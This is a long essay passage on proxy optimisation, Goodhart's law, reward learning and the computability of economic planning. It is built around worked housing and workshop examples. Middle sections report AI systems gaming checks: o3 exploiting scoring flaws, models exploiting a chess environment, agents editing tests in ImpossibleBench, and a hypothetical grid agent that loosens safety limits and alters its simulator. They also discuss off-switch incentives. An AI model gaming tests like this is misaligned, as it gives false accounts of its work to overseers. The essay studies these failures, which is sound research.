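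Suppose a town divides 30 units of land and money among space (x), low rents (y) and keeping neighbours together (z), so that x + y + z = 30. True welfare is ln x + ln y + ln z, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithms make an extra unit matter more to people who have little, and an equal split is best. The official's target is ln x + ln y.

| Split (x, y, z) | Target | True welfare | Welfare with square roots |
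|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 4.61 | 6.91 | 9.49 |
| (14, 14, 2) | 5.28 | 5.97 | 8.90 |
| (14.95, 14.95, 0.1) | 5.41 | 3.11 | 8.05 |
| (15, 15, 0) | 5.42 | falls without limit | 7.75 |

The program takes resources from z because those units could raise the target if used elsewhere, not because the target penalises neighbours. Near the end, between the second and third rows, the target rises by only 0.13 while welfare falls by 2.86.

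Early results can also mislead the town. If it had started at (2, 2, 26), with close neighbours but cramped and expensive homes, moving to (10, 10, 10) would have raised both the target and welfare. Officials would have had good evidence that the target worked until it began to do harm.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when this kind of loss is certain and unlimited. It assumes the following:

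- People's utility U depends on L attributes, is continuous, and rises strictly with each attribute.
- A state s is feasible when C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises strictly with each attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The target is a continuous function of fewer than L attributes and rises strictly with each one it mentions.
- The optimiser moves only through feasible states, and in the end pushes the target as high as it can go, or up without limit if it has no maximum.

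The theorem's condition is that for every utility level u, however low, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u, ignoring the floors, is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u.

The condition holds if and only if, for every utility level u, every such target and every omitted attribute, there is some level B such that optimisation brings utility down to u or lower whenever the attribute's floor lies below B. Utility stays at or below u in the limit if the target settles towards its highest value, and repeatedly returns to u or lower if the target keeps fluctuating.

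To see why, we can start with the state that scores highest on the target among all those with utility of at least u. If we reduce an omitted attribute a little further and spend the freed resources on one the target includes, the score rises above that of every state with utility of at least u. An optimiser that reaches the target's maximum must therefore end in a state with utility below u. This argument applies to every optimisation algorithm, but it doesn't show when the loss occurs, so a slow optimiser might do good for years first.

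The housing example meets the condition if we measure each attribute by its logarithm, which can fall without limit as the resource runs out. Floors make a large difference. If a law set a floor of 5 units for keeping neighbours together, the program would stop at (12.5, 12.5, 5), where welfare is 6.66, close to the best possible 6.91. But legislators can write such a law only after they notice that keeping neighbours together matters.

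The shape of the welfare function matters just as much. Suppose true welfare is √x + √y + √z. Optimising the target still gives (15, 15, 0), but losing z entirely now lowers welfare by only about 18%, because space and low rents can make up for most of the missing company. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because z reaches its floor of zero before welfare falls very far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example has the same feature. A website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the target. Overall utility is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. In the simulation, utility rises at first and then drops below its starting level. If variety and well-being cannot go below zero, though, the result is still bad for the site's users but the loss is limited, because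 maximising the target gives a utility of about 14.1 out of a possible 20.

Leaving something out of the goal is therefore most dangerous when people cannot do without it. Omitting clean water or protection from arbitrary arrest is a worse mistake than omitting street trees.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

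The **regressional** problem arises because a score usually equals true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score partly selects for errors that raise the score. If quality and error follow independent bell curves of equal width, a housing plan that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than the average plan. Choosing by score still helps, but the expected gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score.

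**Extremal** problems arise because a relationship that holds in the usual range can break down outside it. An extra room improves life for a family of five living in two rooms, but we can't infer much from that about life with ten rooms each. The omitted attribute is mainly a problem of this kind.

A causal failure occurs when a planner targets a measure that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, children in larger homes may be healthier because their parents are richer. If so, a planner who adds rooms increases home size without improving the children's health.

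**Adversarial.** People with aims of their own can exploit the measure, as when a landlord lists a cupboard as a bedroom.

How bad the regressional kind becomes depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes recent results by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and his co-authors on what happens when an optimiser selects ever higher scores. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, selection stays useful (benign Goodhart). As extreme errors become relatively more common, the highest scores first stop giving information about quality (weak Goodhart). Eventually, harder selection makes the expected result worse (strong Goodhart).

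Suppose a misplaced decimal point can multiply a plan's score by ten. If a planner compares a dozen plans, the one with the highest score is probably good, but if the planner compares ten million, the highest score is probably the result of such an error. A more powerful search can therefore make the planner's choice worse even though neither the target nor the data has changed.

Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI and want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. They are right that nobody can find the turning point in advance without knowing the true goal. But the mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and they do not show that the errors in a real target have such dangerous extremes.

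### Targets as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers met a similar problem long before AI. A contract can't cover every event, because the parties fail to foresee some, can't prove others in court, and would take too long to write down still others. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that the reward given to a machine is incomplete for much the same reasons.

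"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" borrows the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, with a vase in the way. The reward doesn't mention the vase, so the robot may knock it over. A human worker's contract probably doesn't mention it either, but the worker walks around it, knowing how people regard vases and expecting trouble from the employer, and possibly a court, if it breaks. Human contracts work as well as they do because customs and institutions fill their gaps.

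In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. A fixed wage may then work better than a bonus. Similarly, planners who can count a town's rooms but can't measure whether residents have company may do better to put less weight on the room count.

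LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also starts from the economics of principals and agents, and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. An employer and a worker can at least renegotiate their contract, but a resident whose street is demolished to meet a target never agreed to one, and the official who wrote the target may not lose much from what it leaves out.

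### Targets that mention everything

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks the omitted-attribute model is too narrow. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), he accepts that maximising a proxy can be harmful and looks for a better account of when it is. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report his criticism that a realistic proxy may respond to every attribute people value and merely be simpler than their real values. For example, a life-satisfaction survey has no question about neighbours, but a lonely widow will probably give a lower answer.

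Such a proxy can be much safer. If the official had added company to the target with a tenth of its proper weight, as ln x + ln y + 0.1 ln z, the program would choose about (14.3, 14.3, 1.4), and welfare would be about 5.7, which is well below the best but not a collapse.

But the form of the target matters. Suppose the official writes x + y + 0.9z, which is easier to explain at a council meeting and gives company nearly its full weight. An equal split scores 29. Moving everything out of z scores 30, so the program does that, and under the logarithmic welfare function the loss is again unlimited. The official included every attribute and got the weights almost right, but wrongly assumed that each unit of company is worth the same as the last.

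Cross and colleagues generalise this. They assume that every attribute has an upper and a lower limit, and that both people's values and the target are continuous and rise strictly with every attribute. A state is efficient if nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Under these assumptions, strong enough optimisation of some such target forces people's value down to a level η or below if and only if at least one efficient state has a value of η or below. In the square-root example, the split (30, 0, 0) is efficient because it wastes nothing, but its welfare is 42% below the best possible. Optimising the target x + 0.9y + 0.9z leads to that split.

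They also consider a looser test, in which developers check how often a machine's values differ from people's. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last means a crash. A machine could agree on the first three but value the crash at 1. It would pass any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of cases, and then crash the trains. With more switches, the number of settings grows exponentially, so one wrong setting becomes a tiny share of the total.

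If people consider no state perfect, then any tolerance large enough to let a target score one state wrongly also allows a catastrophic target. When states vary continuously, such targets exist however strict the test is, because a narrow spike at the worst state can make it the target's highest-scoring state while barely changing the average agreement.

These proofs show that bad targets exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. The spike in their proof is not something a machine would naturally learn. Still, a powerful search can find a narrow spike that ordinary testing misses, so a high average test score is weak assurance when the machine will then search for extremes.

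One recommendation is to use designs that search less hard, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster, at most one in ten thousand of the plans in that top 1% can be. But this protection depends on starting from plans that people already know to be fairly safe, which a town has for street repairs but nobody has for whole societies.

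Another natural response is to add attributes and safeguards. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose metrics for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, with rules to stop gains in one area from hiding serious losses in another. This directly addresses the failure of x + y + 0.9z. They say their framework is not ready to serve as an AI's reward function, because its weights have not been calibrated empirically, and they want democratic choices and field trials first. Their caution seems right to me but insufficient, since a trial with mild optimisation would not reveal how the metrics behave under a much stronger search.

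### How much the designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe target would need. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not how the machine brings them about. The planner's W(f(r, s)) is one such objective, because it scores the state that the rules produce. These objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

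They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. A robot with random settings falls over and does little good or harm, while a supremely capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The danger, in their account, therefore comes from competence. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between the levels of these two robots.

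Their theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the target must contain about people's true values if a fully capable machine is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here V is the safety threshold, and v is the average true score from competently pursuing the best goal chosen without any information about people's values, plus half the standard deviation of that score. D measures how far apart V and v are. Each outcome has some chance that a capable machine could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. A small p raises the requirement because the target must identify many safe outcomes in case most turn out to be unreachable.

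With V at 0.5 and v at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the target needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than many photographs. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. The theorem becomes a serious obstacle only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or each outcome is extremely hard to reach. Marklund and colleagues think both are true when an outcome is a complete history of everything a system will observe.

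The weakest assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, which means the machine could not infer anything about a blackout from learning that one a minute shorter is bad. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that p could stay tiny because similar outcomes may be about equally hard to reach. But p depends on the group that is easiest to reach. If the outcomes that keep a town roughly as it is formed one group, and a capable planner could almost always reach it, p would be close to 1 and the multiplier would nearly disappear.

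Their power grid example is more persuasive than the bound. A coding agent has to reduce the number of outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. An engineer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but the agent might find another.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a target with very little information about people's values can improve on the starting point if the machine optimises it weakly enough. The proof assumes that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes do better than others, so that there is something to gain. It shows that a suitable target exists, but not that any target an official writes will work. The result doesn't help a utopian engineer much, because optimising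 weakly means giving up the aim of a perfect order.

### Learning the goal from people

The main reply is that nobody needs to write the target by hand. A machine can learn from people's choices what they value, much as chatbots learn from annotators' comparisons.

Learning reduces the problem, but Maier and colleagues point out that a learned reward model is still a proxy. It is trained on a finite sample of judgements and can pick up accidental patterns, like a vision model that recognises insects by the leaves behind them. The system trained on the reward model may also fail to learn even that target accurately.

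In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised a language model's answers to score well on those. At first the answers' scores rose on both the large model and the models trained on it. With more optimisation, the large model's scores peaked and fell while the others kept rising. Larger reward models and more training data generally lessened the problem. The experiment shows the omitted-attribute pattern in a target that was learned rather than written by hand, although it used a model in place of real people's values.

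Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that nobody can infer an irrational person's preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how that person makes mistakes. For example, a widow who refuses a better flat may want to stay near her neighbour, or she may dread the paperwork, and the two explanations call for different policies.

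A learned target can also reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small amount of reward for an intermediate step can cause severe misalignment in some environments. Suppose a planner earns 100 points for a housing estate that takes a hundred months to build, an average of one point a month. People who judge the planner's work also approve of stockpiling bricks, and the learned target gives two points a month for a full brickyard. The planner then scores higher by keeping the bricks forever than by building with them. This error is easy to make because people often approve of useful steps when they give feedback.

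### Targets that people can revise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid the conclusion of their theorem. One is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in a suitably chosen target is a real gain. But in practice, a machine cannot easily hold constant a long list of attributes that nobody has described to it.

The other is to keep changing the target. Suppose the town has reached (14, 14, 2), where welfare is 5.97, and people notice that neighbours have lost touch. They give the machine a target covering only space and neighbours, and hold rents fixed. It moves the town to (8, 14, 8), where welfare is 6.80. The next target covers space and rents, and leads to (11, 11, 8), where welfare is 6.88. More rounds bring the town closer to the ideal split of (10, 10, 10), although no single target covers all three attributes.

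This procedure works because each target pairs the attribute where one more unit of resources would help most with the one where it would help least. The welfare and constraint functions must be smooth and have a suitable shape, and the machine must leave the third attribute alone. People must also see what has changed and know what they now value most. If the machine may damage omitted attributes for negligible gains, the only policy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also study a machine that doesn't waste resources. It can deliver steady gains if it moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't prevent them from changing its target. A town can use this method more easily to adjust next year's rents than to restore a demolished street.

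A machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept such changes. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modelled a machine that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose it calculates a 60% chance that demolishing a street would benefit the residents by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 10. Acting has an expected value of 2, but letting a person decide has an expected value of 6 if that person knows which outcome would occur and stops a harmful demolition.

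The machine's reason to wait weakens as the person becomes less reliable. If the person judges wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth 2, no better than acting. The reason to wait also disappears if the machine becomes certain about the goal, even if it is wrong. Uncertainty about the goal is therefore useful only if it includes the possibility that people value something the machine has not thought of.

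Marklund and colleagues leave open how far continual learning of this kind can avoid catastrophe. Their theorem covers objectives fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply to a planner that keeps asking people what they want.

### Understanding the goal and pursuing it

Language models make the old stories about literal-minded machines look dated. A model given the official's instruction about rooms and rents can point out, unprompted, that elderly tenants may not want to leave their neighbours. Heylighen argues that such models absorb human values as well as knowledge from their training text. In his view, they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, and the remaining task is to ensure they apply ethical values intelligently.

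This is a strong reply to the claim that machines cannot grasp what people mean, but a weaker one to the worry about optimisation, because a system can understand an instruction and still pursue a high score instead. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought one likely reason was that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of cheating fitted the user's intentions, the model said no all ten times.

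Other tests from that period found similar behaviour. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told models to beat a strong chess engine. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that they could not win by legal play. Marklund and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, which gives coding agents tests that contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions, for example by editing the tests. Stricter instructions and hiding the tests both reduced the cheating.

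These experiments deliberately put models in situations where cheating was possible and honest success was hard or impossible, so the rates of cheating do not carry over to ordinary work. They also tested 2025 models, and later training may have changed the behaviour. But they show that those models could identify what the user wanted and still not do it. A planner would have the same incentive to cheat whenever changing the record of a problem was easier than solving it.

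Better understanding could still help if the town asked a language model how good life would be under each plan, instead of counting rooms. This might work well for ten proposals from the planning office, and the model might catch an omission the officials had missed. But if an optimiser produced ten million proposals, the winner could be one whose description happens to mislead the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same problem with AI systems that oversee others, because the overseer's objective can also be exploited, and argues that better proxies are unlikely to be enough.

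A theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues gives a general mathematical reason for that doubt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies it to everyday requests, treating the prompt as a proxy for what the user intends. In its full form, the theorem covers every random mixture of strategies open to an agent. Unless the proxy and the true goal rank these mixtures in the same order, or one of them ranks all the mixtures equally, the agent can raise the proxy and lower the true goal by switching from one mixture to another. The switch may be trivial, and the strategy that scores best on the proxy may still be good, so the theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but does not show that imperfect targets usually fail.

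*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, and proposes checking a system against proxies it did not see in training. A town could apply this test by optimising for space and rents, then looking at how often residents visit one another, how many ask to move back, and how lonely they say they are. If the target improves while these other measures worsen, officials have a warning. They would have to keep these measures out of the target, because the optimiser would otherwise optimise for them too, and the town would need new ones for the next check.

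## Computing a plan for a whole economy

Once the town has a target, a program has to find the plan that scores highest on it. This may be easy for one town, but published estimates of the computing time for a whole economy range from about six seconds to 10.5 quintillion years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. The estimates differ so much mainly because they are for different problems.

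### Kantorovich's method

In the late 1930s, a Soviet plywood trust asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide several kinds of wood among machines that worked at different speeds. His answer, published in 1939, became linear programming, a way of finding the best plan when the target and all the limits are weighted sums.

Suppose a workshop makes x cabinets, worth 3 each, and y benches, worth 2 each. Either product takes one unit of labour, and the workshop has four. Cabinets also need a machine that can handle only three. The problem is to

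maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, and x and y at least 0.

With two products, the feasible plans form a polygon, and at least one of its corners is always a best plan. The corners here are no production (worth 0), three cabinets (9), four benches (8), and three cabinets with one bench (11), which is the best plan.

The same calculation gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the best score would rise with one more unit of that resource. A fifth unit of labour would make another bench, so labour has a shadow price of 2. One more unit of machine capacity would let the workshop replace the bench with a fourth cabinet, a gain of 1, so machine capacity has a shadow price of 1. The prices also help judge new products. A desk worth 2.5 that needs one unit of labour and one of machine capacity would use up resources worth 3, so the workshop shouldn't make it.

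The machine now has a price, even though nobody bought or sold it. *Von Mises, Kantorovich and in-natura calculation* (Cockshott, 2010) argues that Kantorovich and later mathematicians essentially vindicated calculation in physical units, which Mises had thought could not work, and that few people noticed because Kantorovich and the Austrians ignored each other. This is a good answer to Mises's blast furnace example if the planner already has the values of 3 for a cabinet and 2 for a bench. If we swap those values, the best plan is four benches and no cabinets, the shadow price of labour rises to 3, and the machine's falls to zero. The prices depend on the goal, which the solver takes as given.

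Kantorovich sometimes avoided choosing such weights by fixing the proportions of the goods and maximising the total. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) points out that somebody then has to choose the proportions. If the workshop must make equal numbers of both products, the answer is two of each, which leaves part of the machine idle.

A national planner would need weights for millions of goods. Shalizi doubts that anyone, even a dictator, could have real preferences about all of them. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials or software would have to fill in the details, and details such as whether to make more children's shoes or more work boots are also choices about values.

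### How Soviet planners balanced supplies

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, relied on "material balances" and never ran the economy on Kantorovich's method. Material balances were tables that compared the expected sources of a good (production, imports and stocks) with its expected uses. If the uses exceeded the sources, officials could raise a factory's output target, cut somebody's allocation, or tell factories to use less of the good.

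Each correction affected other tables. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To deliver another 100 tonnes of steel, the economy needs 50 tonnes of coal, which takes 5 more tonnes of steel, which takes 2.5 more tonnes of coal, and so on. The totals come to about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal. A clerk can follow this chain for two goods, but not for thousands of goods that depend on each other. Planners working largely by hand often stopped after one or two rounds of corrections and left low-priority users, such as makers of consumer goods, with shortages.

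Soviet planners also worked with broad categories. Cockshott and Cottrell (1999), in *Economic planning, computers and labor values*, cite a Soviet-era account that in the mid-1980s Gosplan drew up balances for only 2,000 goods in its annual plans. The supply agency and the industrial ministries brought the total to around 200,000, out of some 24 million products. A factory could therefore meet its plan for bearings without making the size that a tractor plant needed.

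Computers might have extended the tables, but *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (Cockshott, 1990) lists poor data and backward machines among the obstacles to using linear programming. *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data.

Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, wanted to fix the flow of data with a national computer network, later known as OGAS. His design of the early 1960s linked a centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local sites. In 1970 the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the Politburo approved only a reduced programme. Ministries then built separate systems for their own factories, and many of these systems could not exchange data. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), puts most of the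 blame on rivalry between institutions, since whoever ran the network would have gained power over the others. The cost of the network was also enormous. Because OGAS was never built as planned, its history is better evidence about Soviet government than about whether such a network could have supported a good plan.

### What Cybersyn did

Chile's socialist government built part of a national system, Cybersyn, with help from the British management theorist Stafford Beer. Martinez describes it as a computerised system for coordinating the entire economy and says it never solved the problems it was meant to address.

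In practice, between 1971 and 1973, Cybersyn mostly monitored state-run industry. Factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a mainframe program checked them for unusual changes. Beer's design gave a factory time to deal with a problem before its superiors heard about it. His team also built a prototype operations room, but it never went into regular use, and an economic simulator remained experimental. The telex network proved the most useful part. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to find out which roads were open and where trucks and supplies were available.

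The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn. Chile had severe shortages in those years, but Martinez also mentions the government's price controls on thousands of goods. Cybersyn did not set those prices or compute a national plan, so it is poor evidence for either side of the argument about optimisation.

### A thousand years, six seconds or 10.5 quintillion years

Oskar Lange, who had proposed the planning board that adjusts prices, wrote in 1967 that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He did not show how he reached that figure, but later estimates include their calculations.

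Shalizi considers the full problem of choosing what to make and how to make it. For the best general methods he knew of, the number of steps is at most proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the permitted error. If m grows with n, the work grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012, commercial software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously reduces this to one second.

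One estimate put the number of products in the Soviet economy in 1983 at 12 million. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With 1,000 places, the calculation takes about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, because the calculation time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error. Raising that error from a millionth to a thousandth halves the time.

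This formula is an upper limit that covers the hardest problems of a given size. Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, argues that such limits do not prove difficult economic calculations impossible. Shalizi notes that the economy doesn't split into separate, easier problems, because every industry competes for labour. He is right, but such a problem can still be much quicker to solve if each constraint involves only a few variables. His estimate of a thousand years is therefore pessimistic, even without counting improvements in computers since 2012.

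Cockshott and Cottrell's six-second figure is for an easier calculation, in which somebody has already chosen the final outputs. As in the steel and coal example, but with 10 million products, the program works out what inputs those outputs require, or how much labour goes into each product directly and through its inputs. Solving the equations exactly by elimination, the method taught in school algebra, would take more than three thousand years on their assumed machine. They reduce the time to 6.3 seconds by assuming that each product has only about 631 direct inputs and by accepting an approximate answer.

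In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi replies to Cockshott's earlier version of this argument. He says the argument shows only that adding up the resources a plan needs is sometimes easy once the plan exists. The calculation assumes a fixed recipe for each product and leaves out the choice between different ways of making the same thing, which was Kantorovich's original problem.

Cockshott and Cottrell do have a way to make these choices. Consumers would buy goods with tokens earned by working. If a product sold for more tokens than the hours of labour it took to make, the planners would make more of it. They would generally prefer the production method that used the least labour in total. If inputs ran short, a second algorithm would move resources towards the industries furthest below their targets. This algorithm may stop at a good plan when a better one exists, but Cockshott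 and Cottrell reply that no real market reaches the best allocation either.

Counting labour is a weaker guide than shadow prices, though. In the workshop, cabinets and benches take equal labour, but only cabinets use the scarce machine. Cockshott and Cottrell discuss a similar case in which Chinese communes all ask for excavators to build dams. The computer finds too few excavators, so a commune applies again with 50 workers, picks and wheelbarrows. This check reveals the shortage, but not which commune would benefit most from an excavator.

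*Central Planning's Computation Problem* (Engelhardt 2013) gives the largest estimate, which Boboc repeated in 2026. Engelhardt leaves out production. He assumes a computer that already has data on how much each of 6 billion people would enjoy any combination of 80,000 consumer goods, and that must divide a fixed stock of them to maximize total enjoyment. This requires about 480 trillion equations, one for each pairing of a person with a good, plus one for each good's total supply. Solving N equations by exact elimination takes about ⅔N³ operations. At the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2013, the calculation would take 10.5 quintillion years.

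Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, objects that elimination is slow. He adds that it doesn't fit the problem, because it cannot rule out giving someone a negative number of shoes. His own program starts with equal shares and repeatedly moves some of each good from people who would benefit less from an extra unit to people who would benefit more. It took about a minute on a desktop to handle 10,000 people and 10,000 goods, and from this he estimated that Engelhardt's case would take about five minutes on a supercomputer.

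However, Cottrell simplified too much by ignoring how one good affects the value of another, as Cwik and Engelhardt point out in *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (2023). A baseball, for example, is worth more to someone who owns a bat. When they include these effects, they still estimate a computing time of only about eight minutes on the 2013 machines. That estimate seems to be a thousand times too low, since Cottrell's desktop timings and their own scaling rule give nearly six days. Either way, a better method removes almost all of the 10.5 quintillion years, and anyone citing that figure in 2026 should have mentioned the correction.

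Cwik and Engelhardt then enlarge the problem to 8.2 billion people and businesses and 373 million goods, the number of products listed on Amazon. They estimate that a machine doing a quintillion operations a second would take 108,529 years to solve it. But they assume that every good can affect the value of every other. If each good interacted with only a thousand others, the computation would take about three and a half months by the same arithmetic.

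| Estimate | Task | Size | Links between goods | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalizi | Choose outputs and methods | 12 million goods in 1,000 places | Worst case | Close to the best | About 1,000 years |
| Cockshott and Cottrell | Find the inputs for chosen outputs | 10 million goods, no locations | About 631 inputs per good | Approximate | 6.3 seconds |
| Engelhardt | Share out finished goods | 80,000 goods, 6 billion people | Every pair | Exact | 10.5 quintillion years |
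| Cottrell | Share out finished goods | 80,000 goods, 6 billion people | None | Approximate | About 5 minutes |
| Cwik and Engelhardt | Share out all goods | 373 million goods, 8.2 billion users | Every pair | Approximate | 108,529 years |

The level of detail explains only part of the difference between the estimates. If we multiply Cockshott and Cottrell's 10 million products by Shalizi's 1,000 places, their formula gives about 28 hours of arithmetic on the same machine, though it would need far more memory. Shalizi's estimate is still much longer because his planner has to choose among possible plans and because he assumes the worst case for how fast computing time grows with the size of the problem.

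### What a faster computer leaves unsolved

All these calculations rely on mathematically convenient assumptions. In linear programming, the ten-thousandth cabinet takes the same resources to make as the first. Many real activities have increasing returns: each unit costs less as output grows, often because of a large fixed cost. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew, fuel and a runway even if the plane is nearly empty.

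A planner therefore has to decide whether to run the flight at all. Each yes-or-no decision of this kind doubles the number of possible plans, so sixty possible factory sites give about a billion billion combinations. Good software can often rule out most of them without checking each one, but no known method does this quickly for every problem of this type. Shadow prices also become less useful. A ticket priced at the cost of carrying one more passenger would be too cheap to pay for the flight, so the planner cannot use that price to decide whether to run it.

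Uncertainty also makes planning harder. If each of 20 suppliers may or may not deliver on time, there are about a million possible outcomes. Planners can choose a plan that does well on average if their errors are random, but Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for managers who lie about what their factories can do. A plan that uses every resource fully also leaves nothing spare to cover a late delivery or to try an experiment that may fail.

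Boboc objects that even a perfect plan fits only one moment, while new goods appear every day. This objection would be decisive if each plan took a thousand years to compute, but it is weaker against Cockshott and Cottrell, who expected to compute a new one every week. Still, faster computing shortens only the time spent computing. Factories may report new figures late, and a builder can't turn a half-finished steel mill into a hospital when the plan changes.

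Markets face these difficulties too, and they do not compute an exact optimum. Increasing returns often lead to monopolies. Prices carry enough information to coordinate everyone only under conditions that Shalizi calls absurdly extreme. He cites work by Robert Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can come close to a set of equilibrium prices faster than any known central method, but the prices they reach depend on who trades first. Even a perfect market would not solve Engelhardt's problem. Cottrell points out that voluntary trades must benefit both sides, so they will not move food from a rich person to a hungry one who can't pay, even if that would raise total well-being.

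The fair comparison is therefore between two imperfect methods. Shalizi thinks planning works in limited areas, which will grow as computers improve, and notes that large companies already plan a great deal internally. But these companies, like the café chain in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, can rely on market prices and a ready-made goal, profit.

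## Experiments in which an algorithm designs the rules

The planning programs described so far decide who makes what and who receives it. Governments more often set rules, such as tax rates, and people then choose how much to work and what to buy. Since 2020 several research teams have run small experiments in which an algorithm chooses the rules and either software or paid volunteers act under them.

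### Taxes for a four-person economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulated four workers who gathered wood and stone on a grid, traded them, and built houses for coins. Some workers earned more per house than others. A planning program set tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years and shared the revenue equally among the workers. The program had access to what the workers earned and owned, but not to how skilled they were.

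Both the workers and the planner used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each worker learned to earn as much as possible after tax for as little labour as possible, while the planner learned to raise a score for the whole economy. In the formula W(f(r, s)), the workers supplied f and the planner searched for r. Training can easily become unstable, because a change in either the taxes or the workers' habits makes the other unsuitable. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then slowly raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100%.

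The score was equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is total income and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. An economy with an income of 1,000 and equality of 0.5 scores 500. One with an income of 650 and equality of 0.8 scores 520, so the planner would choose it despite its 35% lower income. The score also leaves out leisure, so if everybody works longer and earns more, it rises even if they would all have preferred shorter hours.

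The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. In simplified form, it sets the tax on an extra dollar at a given income to

T′ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

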